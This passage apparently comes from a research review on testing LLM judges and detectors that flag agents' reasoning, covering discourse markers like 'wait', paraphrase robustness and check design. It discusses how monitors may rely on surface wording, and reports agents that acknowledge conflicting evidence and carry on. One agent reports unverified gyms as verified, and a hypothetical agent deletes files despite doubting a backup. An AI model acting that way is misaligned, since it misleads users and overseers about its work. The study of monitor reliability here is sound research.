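The results for the Gemma agent were weaker. Nine of 12 flagged runs failed, compared with 17 of 31 unflagged runs, and a gap of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The judge also did no better on these runs than the word counter or the generic judge. Pandya and colleagues attribute much of the decline to 13 Gemma runs with no reasoning text, which the judge could not flag. But eight of those 13 failed, so excluding them leaves 9 failures in 18 unflagged runs and widens the gap only from 20 percentage points to 25.

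They also point out that in the third of Gemma runs with the most reasoning, the failure rate was 30 percentage points higher for flagged runs than for unflagged runs. That gap is consistent with 7 failures in 8 flagged runs and 4 in 7 unflagged runs, so a different outcome in one flagged run would change it by about 12 points. In the middle third, flagged runs failed less often than unflagged runs.

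Three of the Gemma runs that the judge flagged had passed. According to Pandya and colleagues, the agent in each run hedged or double-checked and then resolved the problem, but the judge wrongly classified the hedge as an ignored conflict. Hedging can therefore contribute to a false alarm, at least occasionally. The paraphrase test did not include these runs.

### The paraphrase test

Pandya and colleagues chose eight flagged Qwen runs that covered all five types of conflict and confidence scores from 2 to 4. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the agent's reasoning in each run, with instructions to keep the technical content, conclusions, terms, numbers and approximate length, to reduce or remove markers such as "however", "wait" and "contradicts", and to turn hedged reasoning into direct statements. The agent's commands, their outputs and its other messages did not change. The judge then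 read the new versions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs still flagged | 8 of 8 |
| Runs still flagged, without the two from the judge's prompt | 6 of 6 |
| Total spans | 13 before, 11 after |
| Runs with the same type of conflict | 5 of 8 |

In the Bayesian-network run, the rewrite removed the word "contradicts", but the judge still flagged the same conflict. The judge might have recognised this run, since it was one of the two in its prompt, but it still flagged the other six too.

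The result counts against the simplest worry, that the judge flags a run only because it contains a few telltale words. If it did, and the rewrites removed those words, at least some of the flags should have disappeared. Pandya and colleagues conclude only that the judge's signal is "not wholly dependent" on discourse markers. Even that conclusion needs some caution, because the survival of all eight flags is compatible with a true survival rate as low as 63%, and softening a hedge may change how much of a conflict the agent acknowledges.

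### What the design left out

Pandya and colleagues do not report how many markers the texts contained before and after the rewrite. Their word counter had found only two markers in one of the eight runs, a protein-design task, and five in the Bayesian-network run. A flag that survives the rewrite is weaker evidence in such runs, because the text barely changed. A count for each run would have shown how strong the test was, and whether the judge still flagged runs that had lost dozens of markers.

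The researchers also reworded no unflagged runs. If the terse, direct style of the rewrites made the judge more likely to flag any run, all eight runs would have stayed flagged, and only new flags on previously unflagged runs could have revealed the problem. The researchers also didn't run a sensitivity test, such as changing the agent's next action so that it resolved the conflict and checking whether the flag disappeared. The judge may therefore be responding to the acknowledgement alone, regardless of what the agent did about the conflict.

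The test also omitted a repeat run on the unchanged text. LLM judges can give different verdicts on identical input, even with temperature, the randomness setting, at zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges compare chatbot answers ten times under these conditions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind the strained-coherence judge, an average of 3.57% of verdicts differed between any two runs of one benchmark. Other judges ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of outcomes for individual prompts changed when a similar comparison was rerun, and cautions that judges that classify texts need to be measured separately.

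These rates may not carry over to agent trajectories, but they show why the finer results of the paraphrase test are hard to interpret. All eight flags survived, but two spans were lost and the conflict types changed in three runs. Either random variation or the rewording could explain these changes, and only a repeat run could separate the two. One run also has a published confidence score of 5 in one appendix and 4 in another. This may be an error, or the judge may have read the run twice and scored it differently.

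The changed conflict types matter because a run counts as flagged if the judge finds any conflict in it. The judge could flag one passage in the original and a different one in the rewrite, and the test would still count the detection as having survived. Pandya and colleagues confirm that the conflict was the same in the Bayesian-network run, but they do not report whether the spans in the other seven pointed to the same steps. They could have checked this easily by matching the quoted actions, because the rewrite did not change the agent's commands.

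Claude did both the rewriting and the judging, so it may have phrased conflicts in ways it readily recognises, even after removing the obvious markers. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the test with a paraphraser from a different model family.

### Whether the flags mean what the definition says

Pandya and colleagues say the study's most important limitation is that no human labels confirm that the flagged passages are cases of strained coherence. They show that flags predict failure, but the judge might be flagging something else, such as general self-doubt or long reasoning on hard tasks.

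Human labels would be especially useful because some cases are close calls. In one flagged run, an agent had to recover database records using a log file. It noted at four steps that the file was missing, and eventually said it could work with the five records it had. It then ran another integrity check on the database. Pandya and colleagues count this as ignoring the problem, because by then the evidence was overwhelming. Another reader might see the check as one last attempt to gather information, which the definition accepts as a resolution.

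No other group appears to have repeated the study, but there is separate evidence that agents acknowledge conflicts and then ignore them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 19 of those, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. One agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. In another 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, so a detector that looks for acknowledged conflicts would miss them. The study included only failed runs, so it cannot show whether acknowledging and ignoring a conflict predicts failure. It also used Claude to annotate the runs and did not measure Claude's agreement with human annotators.

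Even a correctly identified conflict may not be what made a run fail. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from different points in failed runs to estimate their chance of success at each step. The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps that LLM judges had labelled as the mistake. Those judges were looking for errors in general, not ignored conflicts, but the result is still a reason for caution about using the detector's flags to show a human reviewer which step to check, as Pandya and colleagues propose.

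## Does removing a discourse marker change what a text says?

Removing a discourse marker sometimes changes what a text says. Readers can often recognise a contrast without "but", although some contrasts are lost. Removing a hedge such as "probably" is riskier because it makes the claim stronger. Pandya and colleagues removed both kinds of expression when they rewrote agent reasoning, so it isn't obvious that every flagged text should have stayed flagged.

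### Explicit and implicit relations

In linguistics, a discourse relation is the connection between two statements, such as contrast, cause or sequence. The relation is explicit when a connective such as "but" or "because" signals it, and implicit when readers have to infer it. Both kinds are common. In *The Penn Discourse TreeBank 2.0*, a collection of annotated newspaper articles, Prasad, Dinesh and colleagues (2008) recorded about 18,500 explicit relations and 16,000 implicit ones.

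Three invented examples show what deleting a marker can do.

Removing "but" from "The jar is labeled 500 grams, but the scale shows 430" doesn't remove the contrast, because the two weights still conflict. A detector of conflicting measurements should flag both versions.

Removing "but" can make a contrast ambiguous. In "Maya took the night train, but she arrived rested," the "but" implies that a night train would normally leave someone tired. "Maya took the night train. She arrived rested." could equally mean that she slept well because she took the train. Both versions describe the same events, but a conflict detector could reasonably flag only the first.

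A hedge lowers the stated confidence of a claim, so removing it changes the claim unless another expression lowers the confidence equally. Without "probably", the sentence "The bridge is probably closed on Sunday" would state the closure as certain.

### Which connectives can writers leave out?

Researchers ran into this problem when they needed training data for classifiers of implicit relations. Labelling them by hand is slow, so the researchers collected sentences with connectives, labelled each one by its connective, and then deleted the connective. For example, a sentence with "but" became an unmarked example of contrast.

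In *Using Automatically Labelled Examples to Classify Rhetorical Relations*, Sporleder and Lascarides (2008) trained classifiers on sentences after deleting their connectives. The classifiers did poorly on sentences that had never contained a connective. Sporleder and Lascarides suggested that the two kinds of sentence might differ in other ways, or that deleting the connective might have changed the meaning.

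*What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?* (Liu, Wan and Strube, 2024) gives evidence that removing a connective can change what a text says. Across whole collections of text, some examples expressed a different relation once the connective was gone, so the original label was wrong for the edited sentence. A paraphrase test has the same problem if the tester assumes that deleting a connective never changes the correct verdict.

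The risk of changing what a text says depends on which relation the marker signals. In *Implicitness of Discourse Relations*, Asr and Demberg (2012) tested whether writers omit connectives more often when readers already expect the relation. They found support for this with causes and consecutive events. In the Penn Discourse Treebank, about two thirds of the relations in the class that includes contrast have an explicit connective, compared with just under half in the class that includes cause. A detector of ignored conflicts therefore depends heavily on relations that writers usually mark.

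*Improving the Inference of Implicit Discourse Relations via Classifying Explicit Discourse Connectives* (Rutherford and Xue, 2015) looks for connectives that writers can drop without changing the meaning. It measures how often writers leave each connective implicit and how much the surrounding words differ between its explicit and implicit uses. A connective that writers often omit, in much the same contexts as they include it, is a good candidate for deletion. Adding training examples from only these connectives improved the paper's classifier, whereas earlier attempts that used all connectives had hurt performance.

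A tester could use the same measures to choose which connectives to delete. But the measures are averages, so a particular sentence may still change meaning when its connective is deleted, and an agent may use connectives differently in its working notes than journalists do in newspapers.

### What does "wait" indicate in a model's reasoning?

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It often contains words such as "wait" and "hmm", which suggest a pause or a change of course rather than joining two statements. These words can look like signs of doubt.

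Discourse markers have some connection with mistakes. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely models were to begin a new paragraph of reasoning with particular words. For R1-32B, a DeepSeek model, the average probability of "wait" was 25.75% in reasoning that led to a wrong answer and 15.40% in reasoning that led to a right one. "Therefore" showed the opposite pattern, at 1.60% for wrong answers and 4.14% for right ones.

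Hard questions could lead models both to make more mistakes and to write "wait" more often. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, reduced this confound by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. For their length, the wrong answers from two DeepSeek models still contained more hedges and more words such as "however" and "wait".

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from counts of such markers. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the share of correct answers. If 76% of answers were correct, a classifier that labeled every answer correct would also score 0.86.

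The marker that accompanies mistakes depends on the model. QwQ-32B and R1-32B build on the same base model, but in QwQ-32B the word most strongly linked to wrong answers is "alternatively", and "wait" is not among the top five. Hwang and colleagues found that the words linked to wrong answers varied with the training method but stayed similar across three sizes of R1 model.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. Eighteen of these models started from base models that hardly used the word and were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still hardly used "wait". Of 14 models trained on examples of reasoning text, 13 adopted the word. The habit therefore seems to come mostly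 from training data, and a model can become much better at mathematics without it.

This matters when an operator uses one detector on several models. A detector that relies on "wait" could look accurate on a model that often writes that word and miss the same behaviour in a model that doesn't. One model in the study, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, rarely wrote "wait" and often began sentences with "but" or "perhaps".

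"Wait" can still carry information in models that use it. Kou and colleagues gave models partly completed solutions, some with an added arithmetic error, and checked whether a word such as "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. During one reinforcement-learning run of OLMo-3, the presence of these words came to distinguish errors from correct steps better. But the model also began writing them more often overall, so a single "wait" is not a reliable sign of an error.

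### Doubt after the answer has settled

A model can write "wait" after it has effectively settled on its answer. Hwang and colleagues cut off chains of thought at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer at each one. When a model got the answer right, this probability had often jumped at some point. Models that wrote "wait" before the jump tended to extend or reconsider their reasoning, while those that wrote it afterward tended to recheck an answer they had already reached.

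To test whether the later reasoning affected the answer, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* changed numbers in chains of thought that the model gpt-oss-20b had written for competition problems. Changing 20% of the numbers that came after the model had settled on an answer left the answer the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when changing 20% of those before that point.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The model could still read its intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were changed, but when the earlier numbers were changed, the experiment also removed the later reasoning, so the model had no correct version to use. The paper also cautions that later reasoning may have uses other than changing the answer, and its experiments did not include agents that use tools.

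How much this matters for a detector depends on what the detector is meant to measure. A late "wait, is that right?" counts as doubt stated in the agent's text, but it is weak evidence that the model is still undecided, because by then the model may have little chance of changing its answer.

### Does reflection continue without the markers?

In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) stopped two DeepSeek models from using about thirty words, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". They either asked the model to avoid the words or set the words' probability to zero as it wrote, so that it could not produce them.

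Blocking the words did not consistently reduce accuracy. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on its first attempt at each problem. The last column is a control in which Yu and colleagues blocked other words that were about as common.

| Test | No words blocked | Reflection markers blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 63.7% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
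| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

Blocking unrelated words produced about half of the improvement on BIG-Bench Hard, so the gain was not all due to reflection markers. The researchers also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and blocking words that prolong reasoning may have helped the model finish within that limit. On the two mathematics tests, the smaller model's accuracy fell by three to five percentage points.

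Yu and colleagues report that the models could still check and revise their work without markers such as "wait", so a text that lacks these markers may still contain reflection. A detector of reflection should recognise a sentence such as "Substituting 4 into the equation gives 11, not 12, so the previous step is wrong", which reports a check and its result without using any of them.

This experiment blocks words while the model is writing, which can change the rest of the chain of thought, whereas a paraphrase test edits finished text. The experiment shows that reflection can occur without certain words, but not that deleting those words from a finished text preserves its meaning.

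### A paraphrase that reduced doubt

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gives more direct evidence that rewriting can remove doubt by accident. The researchers took problems that nine reasoning models had all solved correctly. They cut off each model's chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had another model paraphrase everything up to the cut. The original model then continued from the paraphrase eight times.

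The paraphraser was told to preserve all the information and the order of the steps, but was not asked to remove hedges or discourse markers. Even so, an LLM classifier found doubt in only 6.8% of the paraphrased sentences, compared with 15.3% of sentences in ordinary chains of thought. The models' continuations kept the more confident style, with doubt in 7.6% of sentences.

In one published example, the original reasoning includes "But maybe there's a simpler way to think about it", which the paraphrase replaces with "However, for simplicity, we can directly use N in our calculations." The paraphrase keeps a contrast marker but turns a possibility into a decision.

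The size of the drop is uncertain. The ordinary sentences came from random positions in chains of thought, so the comparison did not pair each passage with its own paraphrase. The doubt classifier may also depend on wording. It agreed closely with human annotators on 400 sentences, but the 200 that expressed doubt were variations on ten typical expressions of it, so the classifier might miss doubt that a paraphrase states in an unusual way.

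The paraphrases affected how well most of the models solved the problems. The table shows the results for mathematics when the cut came 10% of the way through. A score of 1 means the model always reached the right answer. For comparison, the middle column gives the scores when another model added one reasoning step and left the earlier text unchanged.

| Model | One step added | Earlier text paraphrased |
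|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 0.919 | 0.913 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.974 | 0.863 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.988 | 0.832 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.990 | 0.813 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.993 | 0.804 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.851 | 0.791 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.933 | 0.779 |

Six models scored 6 to 19 percentage points lower with the paraphrase, while the other three hardly changed. The gap shrank to about five points or less when the cut came 90% of the way through.

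von Recum and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the loss of doubt, which normally helps a model notice and correct mistakes. Their results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the paraphrases changed many other features of the style. A further experiment on logic problems offers some support. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the share of problems that models solved in most of their attempts by an average of 3 percentage points. The gain after an added reasoning step was only 0.6 points.

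To check whether the paraphrases preserved the reasoning, the researchers also had GPT-5.1 compare 100 originals in each subject with their paraphrases. It labeled 98% of the pairs equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. If these labels are correct, changed reasoning seems too rare to explain the largest drops in accuracy on mathematics.

But GPT-5.1 assessed whether the reasoning steps were logically equivalent, not whether the paraphrase expressed the same amount of doubt. Two solutions can contain the same calculations even if only one includes "I'm not sure this step is valid". They may be equivalent for a detector of mathematical errors, but not for a detector of stated uncertainty.

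The paraphrases were also detectable in the models' activations, where probes could distinguish paraphrased reasoning from the model's own with up to 99.6% accuracy. A probe used as a safety detector could therefore respond to the unfamiliar style of a paraphrase, even if the content it is meant to detect is unchanged.

### When the hedge is the evidence

If a detector is meant to flag stated uncertainty, removing a hedge changes the content it should detect. Suppose it flags "The bridge is probably closed on Sunday" but not "The bridge is closed on Sunday." Both results are correct because only the first sentence states uncertainty, so a paraphrase test that counted the change as a failure would penalise the detector for a correct result.

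Removing a hedge can also change a text so that a detector is right to flag it. If the evidence is weak, a detector of overconfident claims might rightly accept "The medicine may help" and flag "The medicine helps." In both cases, the edit belongs in a sensitivity test.

This problem affects the strained-coherence test because one type of conflict that Pandya and colleagues look for is unresolved uncertainty, in which an agent expresses doubt and then acts without settling it. Imagine an agent that writes "I'm not sure the backup finished" and then deletes the original files. A paraphraser could remove the hedge in two ways:

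- "The backup finished." The agent no longer expresses any doubt, so its action doesn't conflict with its reasoning. The detector should drop the flag.
- "No check has confirmed that the backup finished." The sentence is direct, but the uncertainty remains. The detector should keep the flag.

In such cases, the paraphraser's instruction to preserve conclusions can conflict with its instruction to make hedged reasoning direct. The first sentence is direct but changes the conclusion, while the second follows both instructions.

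At least one of the eight reworded runs involved unresolved uncertainty, and the judge still flagged it after the rewording. That is a good result if the paraphraser kept the doubt in other words. If the paraphraser removed the doubt, the judge either found a different conflict in the run or raised a false alarm.

A lost flag would have been just as ambiguous. The judge might have relied on the hedge as a surface cue, or the paraphraser might have removed the conflict. To find out which, someone would need to read the rewritten passage and decide whether the agent still acknowledges something it hasn't resolved, preferably before seeing the judge's new verdict.

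## How should the reworded texts be made and checked?

A reworded text is useful only if it removes the surface cue and keeps the content that matters to the verdict. This is easier if testers write two lists before rewriting starts. The first covers what must stay: claims, numbers, names, code, the order of events and, if the construct depends on it, how confident the writer sounds. The second gives the exact words and phrases to remove, because an instruction such as "remove hesitant language" leaves the rewriter to decide what counts as hesitant.

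Some words could go on either list. Pandya and colleagues treated "contradicts" as a marker to remove, but "this contradicts the constraint" is also the kind of acknowledgement their detector is meant to find. A rewriter can change it to "this breaks the constraint" and keep the content, but dropping the sentence removes the acknowledgement.

### Five versions of one passage

For example, an agent that has to report how many photos an album contains might find two different counts. The detector should flag any passage in which the agent notices a conflict and continues without resolving it. The reworded passage must keep both counts, the agent's remark that they differ, and its decision about what to report, but it must leave out "however" and "wait".

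| Version | Text | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The task says the album holds 240 photos. However, the folder contains 212. Wait, the counts don't match. I'll report 240. | flag |
| Neutral paraphrase, markers kept | According to the task, there are 240 photos in the album. However, I count 212 in the folder. Wait, the two figures differ. I'll put 240 in the report. | flag |
| Paraphrase without markers | According to the task, there are 240 photos in the album. I count 212 in the folder. The two figures differ. I'll put 240 in the report. | flag |
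| Original, markers deleted | The task says the album holds 240 photos. The folder contains 212. The counts don't match. I'll report 240. | flag |
| Conflict removed, markers kept | The task says the album holds 240 photos. However, I should count them first. Wait, the folder does contain 240. I'll report 240. | no flag |

Each useful comparison changes one thing at a time.

| Comparison | What differs | What a changed verdict suggests |
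|---|---|---|
| Original and neutral paraphrase | the rewriter's general wording | the detector reacts to rewriting as such |
| Neutral paraphrase and paraphrase without markers | the markers | the detector depends on the markers |
| Original and original with markers deleted | the markers, with no rewriter involved | the detector depends on the markers, or dislikes choppy text |
| Original and version without the conflict | the conflict | the detector responds to the conflict, as it should |

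A study that compares only the original with the marker-free paraphrase, as Pandya and colleagues did, cannot separate the first two causes. Suppose a detector flags 100 originals, 88 neutral paraphrases and 80 paraphrases without markers, and no text regains a flag it has lost. The simple comparison would attribute all 20 lost flags to removing the markers. But 12 were lost while the markers were still in the text, so removing the markers accounts for only eight. If deleting the markers from the originals also removes about eight flags, the estimate is fairly secure.

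The last version needs the most care, because an editor can easily remove too much. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer depended on the content of its reasoning by replacing the reasoning with an equally long piece from an unrelated task. This suits their purpose, but a conflict detector might stop flagging a text after such a swap for many reasons. Changing only the sentences that create the conflict gives a clearer result.

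### Rewriters change things nobody asked them to change

The neutral paraphrase is necessary because language models make corrections they weren't asked for when they rewrite a text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this in a test of reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Then they asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos anyway. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model gave lower scores to reviews that began with a vowel.

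Reber and colleagues fix this by rewriting each text twice. GPT-4o rewrote that review to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct result of no effect, because neither contains the typos. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as they added more typos, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

A tester could apply this method to markers by having the same rewriter put "however" and "wait" back into the marker-free paraphrase. But Reber and colleagues' proof of the method relies on two assumptions that could both fail here. The first is that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, yet a model may remove some doubt when it deletes "wait" and add some when it inserts the word. The second is that the effect of those changes on the score adds to the effect of the markers.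 A yes-or-no verdict doesn't fit this assumption because it changes only at the threshold, so the method is better suited to a detector's scores.

### Who or what should do the rewriting?

People can follow the two lists and notice when a sentence's meaning has changed, but they are slow, and they differ on what counts as the same meaning. Pinneri and Louizos included a set of hand-written refusals in their test of guard models, including "I cannot engage in harmful discussions" and "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" Both are refusals, so a guard should rate both as safe. But only the first describes the discussion as harmful, so the pair would be poor for testing a detector of accusations.

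A rule that deletes listed words suits the version with only the markers deleted, because it gives the same result every time. But it would also delete "wait" when it is a command that makes a computer wait, and the "but" in "nothing but". In agent logs, the rule should therefore skip commands, file names and quoted output.

A prompted language model produces fluent text cheaply. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Apart from the unrequested changes, the main drawback for safety research is that a safety-trained model may refuse to rewrite harmful text or may soften it. If it does this mostly with the most harmful texts, the test set loses the cases that matter most.

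Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, largely avoided this problem by using machine translation, which does not refuse. They took 370 harmful requests from public test sets and produced four other versions of each: a back-translation (translated by software into another language and then back into English), a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They used a language model only to write the indirect questions, and then sent all five versions to five chatbots.

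The study is about chatbots' answers, not detectors, but it shows how much an average can hide. No type of rewording made all five chatbots less safe. Only six of 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a significant difference, and most of those showed fewer unsafe answers. Yet 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the chatbot, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because repeating the original wording five times with two of the chatbots never turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. The rewordings also made the chatbots refuse 6% to 18% of a separate set of harmless requests that they had answered in the original wording.

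Back-translation is better suited to making the neutral paraphrase than to testing markers, because the experimenter cannot choose which words it removes. "However" may come back as "but", or not at all. Even the neutral paraphrase must therefore be checked to confirm that the markers are still there.

Some rewrites will fail with any method, and the tester should record what happened to them. Zhou and colleagues set failures aside for a person to review. The software that Liu and colleagues used switches to simple synonym replacement if both of its language models are unavailable. This keeps an experiment running, but texts from two very different methods are hard to interpret together unless each is labeled with its method.

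### Similarity scores

Zhou and colleagues accepted a back-translation only if its similarity to the original lay between 0.30 and 0.88. The measure compares characters:

similarity = 2 × (number of matching characters) ÷ (total characters in both texts)

The upper limit rejects near copies, and the lower limit rejects texts that probably differ too much from the original. Neither limit guarantees that the meaning is unchanged. "The backup finished" and "The backup never finished" have a similarity of 0.86, so this pair would pass both limits.

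Embedding similarity is a more sophisticated check. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. But texts about the same subject get similar embeddings even if they disagree, and changing one word may hardly affect the embedding of a long text.

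Attacks on text classifiers have shown that swapping words for supposed synonyms can change a text's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two methods that made such swaps until a classifier made a mistake. One of them, TextFooler, tried to preserve meaning by using embedding similarity, but it turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other method 2.70, both below the 4 that meant "agree".

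Morris and colleagues then raised the required similarity to 0.90 for each swapped word and 0.98 for each sentence, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, and TextFooler's success rate on three sets of reviews fell from at least 85% to at most 14%. Many of the earlier successes had probably come from changed meaning, but the drop doesn't measure how many, because the stricter limits also rule out some good paraphrases. When they removed only the limit on individual words, the success rate rose to between 53% and 87%, so the sentence limit of 0.98 had little effect by itself.

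A similarity threshold needs its own test, because an apparent failure of the classifier may really be a failure of the check. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) discusses this possibility and considers attacking the check directly. A tester can do something similar on a small scale by changing a number or adding a "not" in one text of each pair, then counting how many pairs the check accepts.

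### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts with the same content should entail each other, so a checker can use a model to test both directions. This catches changes that a similarity score tends to miss. For example, if a rewriter changes "The bridge is probably closed on Sunday" to "The bridge is closed on Sunday", the new sentence entails the original, but the original doesn't entail the new one because the rewriter dropped a hedge.

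An entailment check tests only whether the texts agree on what is true, so it can miss a lost contrast. For example, it would accept changing "but" to "and" in "Maya took the night train, but she arrived rested", because both versions are true in the same circumstances. The entailment model is also a trained classifier that may have shortcuts of its own, and it has far more to compare in a long agent log than in two short sentences. Splitting the log into single claims makes the comparison easier, but the tester then has to check separately that the order of events is the same.

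### Counting the cue

Every study should also show that rewriting reduced the cue, by counting the listed markers in each text and measuring its length before and after. An average can mislead, because a few long logs that lose dozens of markers can hide several in which the count did not change. Studies should also count the markers in the neutral paraphrases, which should contain about as many as the originals.

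The count misses substitutes for the marker. A rewriter told to avoid "however" may write "even so", and the detector may treat the two alike. A tester can check for this by training a new word-count classifier on the rewritten texts. If it still separates the texts that should be flagged from those that shouldn't, some words still distinguish the two groups. Someone then has to read the most heavily weighted words to see whether they are substitutes for the marker or part of the content.

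### Human readers

People remain the best check on meaning if they are asked the right question. Morris and colleagues point out that many studies asked only how "similar" two texts were. Readers may call two sentences similar because they differ by one word, even if that word reverses the meaning. It is better to ask whether the change preserved the meaning, and also to ask about anything else on the list of what must stay the same, such as the writer's confidence.

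The readers should not know the detector's verdicts or which text is the original. They should also see some pairs with a planted error, to check that they are paying attention. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used such checks when trained annotators rated chatbot answers, and removed anyone who failed repeatedly. Even so, all three annotators gave the same rating only 81% of the time. Comparing two texts is less subjective than judging quality, but some disagreement is still likely, and a study of paraphrases should report it.

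Reading only the pairs in which the verdict changed saves effort but biases the result in the detector's favour. The readers will find some pairs whose meaning changed and excuse the detector for those, but they will miss the pairs in which the meaning changed and the detector wrongly kept its verdict. Reading a random sample of all pairs avoids this bias.

### One small model as writer and judge

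Checking paraphrases by hand takes a lot of work, so many researchers use a language model instead. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write the original responses, rephrase each one "while preserving its original meaning and tone", and judge, yes or no, whether each paraphrase had the same meaning.

They tested its judgement on the 1,379 sentence pairs in the test set of STS-B, a benchmark in which people rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5. The main text reports a precision of over 90% on high-similarity pairs, where precision is the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent. The results in the appendix are less favourable. The appendix treats pairs rated 4 or more as equivalent, and its percentages imply the following counts.

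| Rule for accepting a pair | Accepted | Equivalent | Precision | Share of all equivalent pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers yes | 301 | 193 | 64.1% | 57.1% |
| Yes, with a probability of at least 0.95 | 59 | 49 | 83.1% | 14.5% |
| Yes, with a probability of at least 0.98 | 24 | 22 | 91.7% | 6.5% |

At this standard of equivalence, precision passes 90% only if the model rejects almost everything. Counting pairs rated 3 as equivalent also raises precision above 90%, but that standard is too loose for a paraphrase test. Pinneri and Louizos describe the probability cut-off as optional.

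Precision depends on how many pairs are equivalent to begin with, and only about a quarter are in this test set, so the result doesn't mean that a third of their paraphrases were faulty. The model accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and 10% of the others. If four out of five paraphrases were sound, the same rates would give a precision of about 96%. But a faulty paraphrase usually resembles its original more than two sentences from STS-B resemble each other, so the model would probably accept more than 10% of the faulty ones. People would have to read a sample of the paraphrases to find the actual error rate.

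Some published pairs look doubtful. In one, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which excludes only people without permission. That change in meaning may justify some of the rise in Llama Guard's safety score, from 0.21 to 0.90. Another pair turns a statement that people "are required to return" to their national jurisdictions into an opinion that they "should go back to their own country". Errors like these would make guard models look less stable than they are.

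### Why the writer, checker and detector should be unrelated

A model that overlooks a difference between a text and its paraphrase when writing is likely to overlook it again when checking. A checker related to the detector tends to reject the rewrites that the detector would also treat as different, so the remaining pairs make the detector look more stable than it is. A writer related to the detector may also make the content easy for it to recognise, as Pandya and colleagues acknowledged of their own test. Using models from different developers as the writer, checker and detector reduces all three risks.

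Most of the evidence for such family effects comes from studies in which models judge the quality of answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements in which models from four families chose the better of two answers. A judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also warns, so Awuni and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with a Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other judges, counting ties as half a win. All four families' answers did better with a judge from their own family, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma).

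Familiar wording may explain much of the effect of family. Judges assigned words in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned words in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. The result is a correlation, but it matters for paraphrase tests because a rewriter changes how predictable the wording is.

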